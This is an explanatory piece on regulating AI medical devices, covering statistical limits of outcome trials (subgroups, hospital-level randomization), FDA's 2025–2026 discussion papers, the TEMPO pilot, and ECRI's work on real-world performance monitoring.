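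The problem is much worse for subgroups. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the trial would have about 100 patients with the device and 100 without it. If 10% of those without the device had a bad outcome, the trial could reliably detect an effect in that subgroup only if the device reduced the rate to about 1%.

Many AI trials would also have to assign whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because doctors can't easily switch between using an alert and ignoring it. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient there provides less information. With 20 hospitals of 100 patients each, and only 1% of the variation in outcomes due to differences between hospitals, the 2,000 patients would provide about as much information as 1,000 assigned individually. The smallest fall the trial could detect would then be from 10% to about 5.3%, rather than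 from 10% to 6.5%.

A trial of 2,000 participants is far too small for rare outcomes. The MASAI trial of mammogram software, for example, needed about 106,000 women because interval cancers are rare. But 2,000 participants would be ample for a quality-of-life score, since the trial could detect a difference of about one-eighth of a standard deviation.

A single minimum also makes little sense for such a varied list of devices. Applying it to all 1,357 entries would require 2.7 million trial participants, and the 181 authorizations from the first half of 2026 would add another 362,000. Many of these people would be testing products such as noise-reduction software. FDA could instead ask for outcome trials only where a device is likely to change treatment, and have each company choose a trial size based on the smallest benefit worth detecting.

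### What FDA did in 2026

FDA partly agrees with the auditors about the problem. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency noted in a 2025 discussion paper that companies assess many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which do not effectively predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions. But the agency asked for ideas about monitoring devices in use, whereas the auditors want outcome trials. The limits of these tests are also a reason not to expect too much from Phase 0.

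In 2026 FDA released another discussion paper, on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. It proposes ways to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before they go on sale and monitor them afterward, TechTarget reported. The agency accepted comments until October 19. But the paper doesn't impose any requirements, and it would not affect ordinary software that only detects a stroke or measures a tumor.

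The agency has also begun choosing companies for a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The auditors are asking for something close to what the name describes, but only four companies were taking part by September. They include Cadence, which sells an AI-powered system for managing patients' care, and Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors.

In November, the nonprofit ECRI announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part and had begun receiving reports of AI problems through its existing network, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Schabacker gave no timetable or budget.

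This monitoring could catch failures that a trial would miss. If a hospital bought a new scanner and its stroke software began to miss twice as many blockages, regular checks could reveal the problem within weeks. They would not show whether patients were better off with the software, because there would be no similar group without it. Hospitals about to adopt a device could provide that comparison by switching it on at different times, in random order, as four Houston-area hospitals did with Viz.ai's software.
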